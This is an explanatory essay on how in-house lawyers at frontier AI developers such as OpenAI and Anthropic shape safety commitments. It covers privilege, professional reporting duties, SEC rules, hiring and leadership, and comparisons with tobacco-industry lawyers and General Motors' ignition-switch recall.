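# Legal departments at frontier AI companies and their influence on safety decisions

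## What legal departments at AI companies do

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually taken to be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Each employs its own lawyers, known as in-house counsel, and hires outside law firms for particular matters. Much of the in-house work, such as contracts, patents, lawsuits and employment terms, is similar to that at any large company. In-house counsel at AI companies also advise on what a chatbot may do for its users, the terms on which outsiders may test it for flaws, and what the company has to tell a regulator when a model misbehaves.

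People who follow these companies disagree about how their lawyers affect safety. Some think lawyers make safety commitments firmer, because they can tell executives that breaking a public promise has legal consequences. Others think lawyers weaken the commitments by softening the wording and keeping awkward evidence secret. Still others think lawyers mostly carry out the aims of whoever they answer to, so the reporting lines matter more than the profession. The dispute is hard to settle because legal advice is mostly secret and it's easy to mistake a company's decision for its lawyers' decision. When a developer weakens a safety policy, its top lawyer may have urged the change, opposed it, or never seen the draft.

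### The client, and what stays secret

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice from courts and regulators. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a company's privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell its lawyers, not only what top executives tell them. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. If a safety researcher emails a company lawyer that a model gave usable instructions for growing a pathogen, and asks whether the company must report it, the email is probably privileged, but a court can still order the company to hand over the test logs. Copying a lawyer into a business discussion doesn't make it privileged, because the purpose has to be legal advice. In-house lawyers often give legal and business advice in the same meeting, which can make it hard to tell what is privileged.

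Attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, because the company is the client. Under Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every US state has adopted in some version, an organisation's lawyer represents the organisation, acting through its directors, officers and other authorised people. The head of the legal department therefore does not represent the chief executive, even if the chief executive hired them and can fire them. Lawyers ordinarily take instructions from executives, but a lawyer who learns of serious wrongdoing has a duty to report it to someone more senior, up to the board if necessary. Employees sometimes mistake company counsel for their own lawyer. If a researcher confides in company counsel, the company may later choose to disclose what the researcher said.

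Lawyers at a company that exists to make money for its stockholders usually know what their client wants. This is less simple at Anthropic, which describes itself as a public benefit corporation in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files with the securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A lawyer there who recommends delaying a model for safety reasons therefore has some legal footing even if the delay loses money. The directors still decide how much weight to give safety. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of financially disinterested trustees, generally has the power to elect and remove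 a majority of the directors.

### One model, from training to release

Job advertisements and professional biographies show fairly well which lawyer handles which subject. They show less clearly when each lawyer gets involved, so the order that follows is partly inference. For example, a lawyer who works on training data presumably gets involved before training starts.

Intellectual property lawyers are involved earliest. Models learn from large amounts of text, code and images, much of it under other people's copyright, and these lawyers advise on what the company may use and under what licence. At Anthropic, the head of intellectual property is David Eramian, who works on data usage, licensing structures and product development, according to World IP Review's profile *David Eramian*. If the advice is wrong or the company ignores it, the problem passes to litigation counsel, who run lawsuits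 and deal with investigators. Legal Dive, covering a change of general counsel at OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT, listed copyright claims by the comedian Sarah Silverman and several authors, a suit over scraping personal data, and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer-protection regulator). OpenAI's legal department had recently hired a former in-house litigation leader from Google as deputy general counsel.

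Employment lawyers deal with the company's relationship to its staff rather than with a particular stage of a model's development. They write the confidentiality and equity terms that researchers sign when they join, and the documents the company gives them when they leave.

While the model trains, policy counsel work on laws that haven't been passed yet. Ben Rossen, a former Federal Trade Commission attorney, heads this work at OpenAI. According to his conference biography, BBB National Programs' *Ben Rossen*, he leads the analysis of AI legislation worldwide and guides the company's strategy on frontier model regulation. Anthropic also has a policy counsel team, and both companies call theirs Policy Legal. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told Mehta (2026), in *Redefining the In-House Role in the AI Era*, that the company is open to thoughtful regulation even if it means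 more compliance work and more exposure to enforcement, and that her lawyers have become used to proposing policy instead of reacting to it. She also said that the company tries to make clear to regulators when it is stating facts and when it is arguing for an outcome. If it does this in practice, that would differ from how most corporate lawyers approach regulators. But the interviewer, Sonal Mehta, is a partner at WilmerHale and Anthropic's outside counsel, the interview ran as sponsored content, and she did not ask for an example.

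Once a law passes, regulatory counsel have to turn it into something engineers can follow. Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel*, a job advertisement asking for at least eight years' experience, describes a lawyer who interprets technology rules across the EU, the US, the UK and the Asia-Pacific region, finds the requirements they share, and builds compliance programmes that cover all of them. The same person builds relationships with regulators, represents the company in industry associations, and helps Policy Legal spot hard-to-implement provisions in bills before they pass. A company that consulted this lawyer only at launch would be too late to follow rules on how it tests a model or documents its training.

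During testing, a developer applies its safety framework, the published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best-known examples. A developer may also have an internal safety review body that examines a model before release, such as OpenAI's former Deployment Safety Board. Lawyers are involved around this stage. Anthropic has advertised for a lawyer (*Safety & Security Counsel*, deadline 11 September 2026) to advise on red-team programmes, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, as well as on bug bounties and internal and external testing arrangements. An outside tester needs a contract, which can determine what the tester may see and publish.

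Product counsel, the lawyers who advise the teams building and releasing a product, do most of their work in the run-up to launch. Law360 Pulse's *AI Co. Anthropic Hires Legal Lead For Claude Chatbot* reported that Anthropic's legal lead for Claude is a former founder and chief executive of Akiva AI. Safety lawyers at the company help design the usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with the model. Anthropic's September advertisement lists the areas these policies cover as weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, users' wellbeing, influence operations, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). They also advise on how to turn a written policy into a detection system, when to act against an account, and how users can appeal.

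After release, lawyers respond to incidents at short notice. Anthropic's *Product Counsel, Safety*, a job advertisement with a February 2026 deadline, describes the role as the "first-line legal contact" for security, privacy and product events and for "AI behavior events", which presumably means cases where the model itself has done something it shouldn't. During an incident, this lawyer gives advice in real time, determines whether the law or a customer contract requires the company to notify anyone, and advises on preserving evidence. Between incidents, the lawyer writes playbooks setting out whom other staff should call. The September advertisement adds "sensitive escalations", cases that staff pass upwards because a government, the police, a regulator or the press is involved.

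These job advertisements suggest that lawyers advise on most safety questions but don't make the final decision. Anthropic, for example, describes the work with the verbs "partner", "counsel" and "support". Lawyers have a more direct role when something goes wrong. Anthropic wants its product counsel to draft the customer notifications, regulatory filings and external communications about an incident.

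The job also seems to have grown within the year. In February Anthropic asked for three years' experience and offered $205,000 to $265,000. In September it preferred four to eight years or more, offered $265,000 to $335,000, and wanted someone who would often have to create a legal framework where none existed. These may be two posts at different levels, and the February role already included some policy development. But only the September advertisement mentions usage policy design, safeguards research and testing arrangements.

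Neither posting, nor the one for regulatory counsel, mentions drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy or approving a release. This is weak evidence that lawyers don't do either, since companies seldom recruit their most senior lawyers through a public job board. The closest thing to a direct statement is about OpenAI, where Rossen advises on internal governance structures for the responsible deployment of models, according to BBB National Programs. Advising on how a review process should work gives a lawyer some influence over releases, but much less than a vote on a particular release would.

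Mehta writes in her introduction to the interview that Anthropic had a handful of in-house lawyers when Sridhar joined, just over two years earlier, and that Sridhar's own team now has roughly a dozen. The company employs about 5,300 people, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on its share offering by the blogger thezvi. Sridhar's team is only part of the legal department, but a dozen lawyers can't attend every meeting. Anthropic's answer in the September advertisement is "self-serve legal guidance", written for people who aren't lawyers. AI also does some of the work. *I absolutely rely on Claude*, a Legal Business article on how Anthropic's lawyers use the company's own model, describes in-house teams doing more of their routine work themselves. An engineer with a legal question may often get a document containing only judgements that a lawyer made months earlier about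 a different model.

### Who runs the departments

The general counsel is the lawyer who runs a company's legal department. Some companies have a chief legal officer above the general counsel. At OpenAI, the executive at the top of the legal reporting line has a broader role than a chief legal officer.

Jason Kwon became OpenAI's general counsel in 2021 and held the post through the launch of ChatGPT. He is now chief strategy officer, and according to Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon*, a speaker's biography, he oversees policy, legal, risk, social impact research, people and international work. His former deputy, Che Chang, succeeded him as general counsel. Chang had previously led the legal teams for artificial intelligence and machine learning at Amazon Web Services, and Legal Dive noted that he and Kwon had both worked at the law firm Goodwin Procter at around the same time. OpenAI's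 legal, risk, government relations and personnel staff therefore all answer, through one or two layers of management, to Kwon, its former top lawyer. This could be read as a lawyer's habits spreading through the company or as the legal department losing a separate voice, and the reporting lines alone don't show which reading is right.

Anthropic has changed its general counsel twice in about a year. In August 2025 it hired Jeffrey Bleich, a litigator and former ambassador to Australia, for the role. He reported to his predecessor, Brian Israel, who had become chief legal officer, the company confirmed to Bloomberg Law (*Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm's Funding Push*, 2025). In August 2026 Bleich moved to a job coordinating with foreign governments, as *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* (Perez, 2026) reported on the 25th. His successor, Elena Leichty, had been an associate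 general counsel at Anthropic since 2023, according to Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*.

Israel is very probably still above Leichty. The cover of Anthropic's October registration statement lists him first and her second among the company's own people who are to receive copies, but it gives no titles.

Earlier that August, Anthropic also created the post of chief global affairs officer for Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, discussed the appointment in the context of a Pentagon blacklisting of the company and disputes over export controls. Anthropic has separate chiefs for law and government relations, while OpenAI has put both under Kwon.

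Google and Microsoft have many businesses besides frontier models, and their lawyers have long risen to leadership roles beyond the legal department. Kent Walker joined Google as general counsel and went on to run its global affairs. Brad Smith was Microsoft's general counsel before he became its president. Meta's chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead, left for Apple in early 2026. xAI's head of legal, Robert Keele, left in August 2025 after little more than a year.

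### What outsiders can know

Lawyers' titles and duties are easy to document. Showing that a particular lawyer changed a particular safety decision takes a different kind of evidence, and every source of that evidence is biased in some way.

Court records are the best of the available sources, because a judge can force a company to produce documents it would rather keep private. But the company can withhold legal advice as privileged. The other side then usually gets only a privilege log, which lists the withheld documents with dates, names and a bland description of each. The log can prove that a lawyer took part in a discussion, but it doesn't show which side the lawyer took. The documents that do become public were picked by an opponent because they were damaging.

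Leaks can expose privileged documents and show their actual wording. But the leaker chooses what to release, and a single memo seldom shows whether the company followed it. Former staff can supply that context if they are free to talk, but many have signed confidentiality terms, and those who speak anyway are often the ones who left angry. Former company lawyers would be the best witnesses but are the least likely to talk, because their duty of confidentiality to the company continues after they leave.

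Published safety frameworks don't include earlier drafts or identify who wrote each clause, so a vague clause could reflect either a lawyer's caution or a scientist's uncertainty. Comparing two versions shows what changed but not who asked for the change.

Securities filings are a newer source for this industry, and lawyers shape them heavily. Investors can sue over a risk that the company left out, so companies have an incentive to list everything. Anthropic's statement has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. But thezvi read the same document and found it mostly boilerplate, with existential risk mentioned briefly and the danger played down so that the company sounds normal. Both accounts can be right, because a company that has to mention every risk but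 also wants to sell shares has good reason to mention the worst one briefly.

The remaining evidence is what companies and their lawyers say about themselves. Job advertisements are good evidence of what a company wants its lawyers to do, but they don't show what any lawyer did, and they are written to attract applicants. Biographies go out of date and leave out unflattering facts. Stanford Law School's *Hon. Jeffrey Bleich* (2026) describes him as the general counsel who leads Anthropic's legal team, though in 2025 he was reporting to Israel. The praise in Eramian's profile seems to come from outside lawyers he hires. General counsel also tend to avoid specifics in interviews. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, for example, Frazier and Bleich (2025) discussed legal uncertainty in AI governance and what Bleich had learned at the self-driving-car company Cruise. Bleich could hardly say much more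 while he is general counsel, because the decision to disclose his advice on any particular release belongs to Anthropic.

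## The view that company lawyers strengthen safety commitments

The most favourable view of in-house lawyers is that they help a frontier developer keep its safety promises. An executive who wants to skip a promised test or mislead a regulator will usually need a lawyer's help, and the lawyer can refuse and take the matter to the board. Most of this argument comes from other industries. The theory comes from scholarship on corporate wrongdoing, and the professional rules behind it took their present form after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, long before AI safety frameworks existed. AI companies' lawyers describe their work in ways that fit the argument fairly well, though lawyers have an interest in presenting their own advice as useful.

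### Withholding cooperation

The central idea comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who might be able to prevent a wrong but are not mainly responsible for it or its main beneficiaries. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, a listed company must publish accounts that an independent auditor has examined, so an auditor who finds invented sales can cause the company serious trouble by declining to approve the accounts. Unlike a whistleblower, the auditor doesn't have to speak to the police or a journalist.

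Gatekeeping works only under fairly demanding conditions. The company must need the gatekeeper's cooperation and be unable to get it elsewhere. A law firm's refusal to sign an opinion achieves little if a rival firm will sign it. The gatekeeper must also learn of the misconduct in time and be willing to refuse a paying client, which is one reason to penalize gatekeepers who go along with misconduct. Gilson (1990) considered whether lawyers could restrain companies from suing for strategic reasons, and asked both whether lawyers will want to be gatekeepers and whether clients will let them.

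In-house lawyers at a frontier developer meet some of these conditions better than others. They can learn about a problem early because they work closer to the researchers than any outside auditor does. Their power to block a decision depends on the task. A company can hardly answer a subpoena or negotiate a contract with an outside tester without a lawyer, but it can release a model without one, since American law doesn't require a lawyer's signature on a release. In-house lawyers also have only one client, so they may lose their salary and shares if they refuse an instruction, whereas an outside lawyer may lose a client. The argument therefore holds only if the company gives its lawyers a point in the process where they can say no, or the profession requires them to say it.

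### What AI companies' lawyers say about their work

In Stanford Law School's interview *How Agentic AI Is Redefining the Role of the Product Counsel*, Mark Pike, an associate general counsel at Anthropic, described guidance and ready-made prompts that product teams use by themselves. These follow the company's risk matrix and at certain points instruct the team to stop and talk to a lawyer. "The guardrails don't replace the lawyer, they route to one," Pike said. Before a product ships, the lawyers do a final review of everything that involved legal guidance. A launch calendar also prompts new product managers to contact the legal, safety and security teams.

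Pike's team can also learn about problems early through AI agents that read the company's code. The lawyers built them because Anthropic's staff now develop features so quickly that the old launch cycle of six to eight weeks has gone. The agents often detect a product before anyone sends the lawyers a description of it, and few auditors can see that much. But Pike also said that all legal teams fear a reputation as "the department of no", and his own team introduced itself to the product staff with a home-made video game. Being likeable may lead engineers to tell the lawyers more, but it may also make the lawyers slower to object. Pike did not describe a launch that his team had stopped.

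In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025), OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, said that lawyers who understand the technology work inside the product and research divisions, that technical staff listen to them, and that "we'll put our foot down when we need to". His team had roughly 90 lawyers at a company of about 3,000 people. He also said he tries to teach the team that they won't get everything "a hundred percent perfect".

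The article also covered a launch that tests his claim. When OpenAI released its video app Sora 2, it let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owners had opted out. Film studios and others protested, and three days later the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would ask owners to opt in instead. Chang defended the original decision as the product of a "thoughtful, deliberative process" that included consulting rightsholders before and after the release. OpenAI was already defending numerous copyright suits, so its lawyers almost certainly knew about the risk. They may have objected and lost, or thought the risk worth taking. In either case, public anger changed a policy that earlier legal advice had not. Lawyers might fight harder over a model that could kill people, but Chang gave no example of that.

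Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told Mehta that great lawyers there ask whether something is right for the company's mission, even if a conventional company wouldn't do it. At least one example supports her statement that Anthropic is open to regulation. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, the company endorsed California's SB 53, which protects AI whistleblowers and requires developers with large revenues to report on their standards and any incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It isn't public whether the lawyers argued for the endorsement or only went along with it.

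A copyright case is a better example of how legal reasoning can change what an AI company does. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for using their books to train Claude. According to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic lawyers predict AI automation for junior attorney work* (2026), Ethan Forrest, Anthropic's head of product legal, told Stanford law students that the company thought its defence was strong but settled because the possible damages were too large. The law allowed up to $150,000 per work, and the datasets held millions of books. Damages for one million books at that rate would be $150 billion. A lawyer who can warn a chief executive of a loss that large can influence the decision without having a veto. The maximum fine for breaching SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which gives a lawyer a much weaker argument at a company of Anthropic's size.

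Employers also influence which dangers their lawyers look for. OpenAI's job advertisement *Counsel, Product (Research)* describes a lawyer who works with several research teams while they plan and develop models, early enough to affect how the models are built. But the listed duties are to identify "copyright, regulatory, privacy, and other legal risks", and the company wants significant copyright experience. Catastrophic misuse might come under regulatory or other legal risks, but OpenAI doesn't mention it. A good lawyer in this job could do a lot to protect authors' rights while rarely working on risks such as biological weapons.

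Jeffrey Bleich, Anthropic's general counsel until August 2026, might be a better example because he had worked on physical safety. Los Angeles Times' *Honoree*, a promotional profile, credits him with helping to develop the safety management system at the self-driving-car company Cruise, where he was chief legal officer. If that is right, a company lawyer helped build a safety programme instead of just reviewing one. Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023) reports that Cruise later withdrew all 950 of its driverless cars from American roads amid safety concerns. The withdrawal doesn't show what Cruise's lawyers had advised, so it neither confirms nor undermines the profile.

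### Reporting up, and going outside

Lawyers have professional duties that apply even when their employer gives them no formal role in a decision. The most important here is the duty to report serious wrongdoing to more senior people in the company, under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13*. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it has tested whether a new model can help with biological weapons. If a company lawyer then discovers that a vice-president cancelled the test and knew the statement was false, the rule could require the lawyer to report this to the vice-president's superiors.

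The lawyer's duty begins only when they know about the misconduct, so a vague suspicion isn't enough. But they can't avoid the duty by ignoring what is obvious. The Oregon State Bar explains that, in Oregon, circumstances can show what a lawyer knew. The misconduct must also be likely to cause the company substantial injury, and it must either breach a legal duty to the company or break the law in a way that others could reasonably attribute to the company. A false statement to a regulator about a dangerous model would probably qualify.

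The lawyer must then do what is reasonably necessary in the company's best interest, considering how serious the violation is and how much responsibility the person involved has. They might start by asking the vice-president to correct the statement. If the vice-president refuses, the lawyer would normally go to the general counsel, then the chief executive, and if necessary the highest authority that can act for the company. The D.C. Bar notes that this is ordinarily the board, though the law sometimes gives the role to others, such as the independent directors. At Anthropic, the lawyer would therefore ultimately go to the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of its members.

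A chief executive might fire the lawyer to end the matter. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who reasonably believes they were dismissed for reporting must take the steps they reasonably think necessary to make sure the company's highest authority knows about the dismissal. The directors may still do nothing, but they can't easily claim later that they weren't told.

If the board won't deal with the problem, the American Bar Association permits, but doesn't require, the lawyer to reveal confidential information outside the company. The conduct must clearly violate the law, and the lawyer must reasonably believe that it is reasonably certain to injure the company substantially. The lawyer may disclose only what they reasonably believe is necessary to prevent that injury. The permission doesn't cover lawyers engaged to investigate the alleged violation or to defend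 the company against a claim, so an outside firm investigating an incident usually can't rely on it.

Rule 1.6, the general rule on confidentiality, separately allows a lawyer to reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, whether or not anyone is breaking the law. This sounds closer to what people worried about AI would want, since it protects the public directly, while Rule 1.13 mainly protects a company from its own staff.

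Some jurisdictions have adopted these rules with changes. The District of Columbia, for example, did not adopt Rule 1.13's wider permission to disclose confidential information, according to the D.C. Bar. OpenAI wants its research counsel to be licensed or qualified to practise in California, so a lawyer in that job has to follow California's version. A researcher in San Francisco therefore can't rely on the model rule to know whether company counsel may alert the authorities.

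Outsiders can't count how often lawyers at AI companies report up, because the reports are confidential. Supporters of the view could reply that the duty often works without a report, since the vice-president may correct the statement as soon as the lawyer mentions the board. That is plausible, but an executive who knows the lawyer would have to report up may also stop inviting the lawyer to meetings.

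### Lawyers who practise before the SEC

Some company lawyers have an additional duty under US federal law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent companies before it. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) adopted these standards, known as Part 205. They require a lawyer to report evidence of a material violation of securities law or a similar breach, normally to the company's chief legal officer. If the response is inadequate, the lawyer has to report the evidence to the board's audit committee, its independent directors or the full board. This duty begins earlier than the one in Rule 1.13 because the lawyer needs only credible evidence of a violation, not knowledge that one has happened.

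Part 205 could affect safety through what a company tells investors. If a developer's share prospectus describes a testing programme that the company has abandoned, a securities lawyer who sees the evidence may have to report it. Even if the programme was voluntary, a materially false description of it can break securities law. Part 205 probably doesn't apply to a product lawyer who never works on such documents.

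The standards apply to lawyers for "issuers", which broadly means companies whose securities are publicly traded or that have filed a registration statement to sell securities and not withdrawn it. They have applied for years to lawyers who represent Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, before the SEC. They have applied to Anthropic's securities lawyers since October 2026 at the latest, when the company filed its registration statement. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok chatbot, went public in June (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

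It is less clear whether Part 205 applied to OpenAI's lawyers in June. Condon reported that the company had just filed documents with regulators for a share offering, but didn't specify which ones. Companies can send the SEC a confidential draft before publishing a registration statement, and securities lawyers usually distinguish between submitting a draft and filing the statement. If OpenAI had only submitted a draft, Part 205 probably did not yet apply to its lawyers, but it would once the company filed publicly.

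Under the SEC's *Sanctions and discipline*, the SEC can censure lawyers who break these standards, or bar them temporarily or permanently from practising before it. The same provision protects lawyers who comply in good faith from discipline under inconsistent state standards. Part 205 overrides conflicting state standards, according to the SEC's *Purpose and scope* (2003). This could matter in states with strict confidentiality rules, because Part 205 lets a lawyer tell the SEC about a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. A company's securities lawyers may therefore be freer to disclose a threat to shareholders' money than its other lawyers are to disclose a threat to the public.

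### Risks that break no law

These duties mostly depend on a breach of law, and many catastrophic AI risks involve no breach until someone gets hurt. Suppose a developer's scientists estimate that a new model has a 2% chance of helping somebody start a pandemic, and the chief executive decides to release it anyway. The company has been honest with regulators, customers and investors. It has either followed its safety framework or changed it beforehand. The lawyer may have nothing to report under Rule 1.13 or Part 205. The exception in Rule 1.6 for preventing death wouldn't help much either, because it requires the death to be reasonably certain, and a 2% chance is far below that.

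Laws that make safety frameworks enforceable would make some dangerous decisions illegal. Rules outside the US may do the same. Forrest and Sridhar said that Anthropic's lawyers spend as much time on international rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, as on American law, according to The Stanford Daily. But no legislature can list every dangerous decision in advance, and the decisions that most worry people often involve capabilities that nobody has seen before.

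Supporters can partly answer this by pointing out that a lawyer may take an important matter to the board even without a duty to do so. A comment in North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* explicitly allows this when the lawyer reasonably thinks the matter is important enough to raise in the organisation's best interest. A general counsel could therefore tell directors about the 2% estimate. A head of safety research could tell them too, and would probably understand the estimate better, but directors are used to hearing from the general counsel and may listen more carefully to someone who can explain what a court might later hold them responsible for.

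Lawsuits over past harm make company lawyers' warnings more persuasive. Condon reported that in June 2026 OpenAI faced a subpoena from several states about users' safety, a suit from a woman who blamed ChatGPT for her daughter's suicide, and a suit by Florida's attorney general over two shootings. OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support. Whatever the courts decide, a lawyer can now cite these cases when arguing for better protection of vulnerable users before the next launch.

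This probably makes lawyers most useful against harms that happen fairly often and that victims can trace to a product. The reasoning is weaker for a pandemic or a loss of control over a model. There may be no earlier case to cite, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. A disaster larger than that wouldn't cost the company any more in court, so the lawyer's estimate of its legal exposure would understate the danger to everyone else.

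## The view that company lawyers weaken safety commitments

Critics of company lawyers start from the same difference between legal exposure and danger. A company usually judges its legal department by the lawsuits, fines and damaging disclosures it avoids, and lawyers can avoid all of these without making the product any safer. They can persuade colleagues to write less down, promise less, or keep more of their findings secret.

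Suppose a frontier developer has promised that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release, and its counsel changes "will" to "may, where appropriate". The company can now skip the test without breaking its word, which lowers its legal risk but doesn't make its models any safer. Counsel might also ask researchers to discuss a worrying result by phone instead of email, or to send it to a lawyer first so that the company can claim privilege. AI companies have faced complaints about this kind of secrecy, over OpenAI's old exit agreements and over lawyers' edits to research papers.

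A lawyer can do all this with good intentions, because the blame is uneven. If a memo about a known flaw turns up in court, executives will ask why the legal department let anyone write it. But probably nobody will find out if a lawyer talks a researcher out of a test that would have saved lives.

### A test that creates evidence

Imagine that a researcher wants to test whether a chatbot starts giving dangerous advice about combining medicines after several hours of conversation. The researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that it does. Fixing the flaw would cost $60 million, mostly in delayed sales. If the flaw exists and the company never tests for it, its lawyers expect it to pay injured users $50 million. If the company runs the test, finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, they expect it to pay $200 million, because the results would prove that it knew about the flaw and a jury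 could add punitive damages. These figures are invented and leave out the small cost of the test.

| What the company does | Cost if the flaw exists | Average cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $50 million | $5 million |
| Tests, and fixes the flaw | $60 million | $6 million |
| Tests, and ignores the flaw | $200 million | $20 million |

Refusing the test saves the company $1 million on average, so a lawyer who counted only its costs would discourage testing. But many injured people never sue, and others can't prove what hurt them. The true harm to users might be $300 million, five times the cost of the fix.

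The case in the last row probably explains much of lawyers' caution, because counsel can't make executives fix what the researcher finds. If counsel thinks there is an even chance that executives will ignore the result, testing costs $13 million on average. Lawyers therefore have the most reason to discourage tests at companies that handle bad news poorly, which are also the companies whose users most need the tests.

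Counsel should instead press for the test when a court would punish the company for not running it. If the damages for an untested flaw rise from $50 million to $150 million, not testing costs $15 million on average, which is enough to make testing the better choice. A court might do this if the company had publicly promised the test, if its rivals ran it routinely, or if users had already complained. Avoiding the test also protects the company less when the victims' experts can run it themselves. They can test a public chatbot by holding a long conversation with it, but they can't examine a model that the developer uses only internally, so the legal pressure to test is probably weakest for internal models.

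### Lawyers and tobacco research

In 1986 J. Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at the cigarette company Brown and Williamson, was reviewing research at BAT, its British parent, when he noticed a project on how the airways retain smoke particles. "Such data could be used by the plaintiff," he wrote in a memo reproduced in Frontline's *Act III, Scene 1*, part of an American public television site on the company's papers. According to Frontline, the memo ended with a list of projects that the company would claim not to know about.

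A year earlier, Wells had said he marked research files as "deadwood". He suggested that the head of research have them boxed for possible shipment to BAT, and that nobody make notes about it. Frontline's *Act III, Scene 2* adds it isn't clear whether anyone carried out the plan.

These documents reached the public through a leak, Congress and a former BAT officer. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of studies of them in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. One of the studies, *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995), examined how the industry's lawyers responded to the threat of lawsuits. A companion paper, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), examined how lawyers helped choose which outside projects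 to fund. Both papers attributed control of the research to lawyers.

For *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"*, Guardino and Daynard searched an online archive of formerly secret industry documents. They found that company lawyers had vetted in-house research, told scientists not to publish potentially damaging results, and taken steps to manufacture legal privilege for sensitive documents. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that lawyers had played an "absolutely central role" in the industry's fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

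The tobacco companies' defence is easiest to see in Minnesota's lawsuit against them. The state wanted the court to apply the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from advice that a client seeks in order to further a crime or fraud. After hearings in July 1997, the court's special master, Gehan, set out both sides' evidence in *Report of Special Master*. The state relied partly on complaints from scientists. In 1978 the chairman of the scientific board at the industry-funded Council for Tobacco Research suggested renaming it the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The state also produced a 1979 memo in which Wells outlined a plan to bring scientific information under privilege by having BAT send documents without trying to separate those that concerned litigation from those that didn't.

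The companies answered that the Council had given about $282 million to some 1,100 independent scientists, whose work led to roughly 6,100 publications. Some of these linked smoking to lung cancer, and Gehan noted that the record contained no evidence that the Council had stopped a grant recipient from publishing. This is a reasonable defence of the grant programme, but it doesn't answer the complaints about in-house research. One of the companies' own exhibits showed industry counsel directing three other categories of research.

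Tobacco executives, like the lawyers, seem to have wanted less research. In 1980 Robert Seligman, a research executive at Philip Morris, listed "subjects to be avoided", including any attempt to relate human disease to smoking. According to a BAT scientist's 1970 memo, the president of Philip Morris had complained to his counterpart at R.J. Reynolds about Reynolds's biological studies, and Reynolds then closed the department that ran them. Lawyers added legal privilege, which scientists and managers couldn't have claimed without them.

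Like a tobacco company, a frontier AI developer does much of the research on its own product's dangers and controls who sees the results. But admitting that cigarettes harmed people in ordinary use threatened the tobacco companies' whole business, while a developer that finds a dangerous capability can often retrain the model or add safeguards and keep selling it. AI companies also discuss catastrophic risks in public, which makes it harder to deny those risks outright. The comparison may become closer as lawsuits accumulate, because lawsuits give company lawyers more reason to keep findings secret, though they also help those lawyers argue for safety. Frontline describes a siege mentality at Brown and Williamson in the late 1980s, when a smoker's family won the first damages award against a tobacco company for lung cancer, a verdict that was later overturned.

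### General Motors' ignition switches

The lawyers at General Motors (GM) behaved differently. From 2002 the company sold small cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM didn't recall them until February 2014, and it has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have played a part. Its board asked Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall took so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) was marked privileged but became public a week later.

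The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) provides a second account in an attached statement of facts. GM admitted those facts in a deal with prosecutors, who deferred criminal charges while the company forfeited $900 million. In 2005 a senior GM lawyer reviewed and approved a press statement acknowledging that drivers could turn off the engine by bumping the key. GM then told the press that it didn't consider this a safety concern. The engineers studying the problem hadn't yet realised that the airbags would fail too.

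By early 2011 at the latest, some GM lawyers knew that several airbag failures involved an "anomaly" in the ignition switch. One of these crashes had killed a nursing student in Tennessee. Valukas told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that outside counsel had warned GM that it might be liable for punitive damages because it had ignored the problem for so many years. GM settled the Tennessee case, which removed the risk of a punitive verdict there, but left the cars on the road for more than two years after that. Critics of company lawyers expect this outcome because a settlement reduces liability even if nobody repairs the switch.

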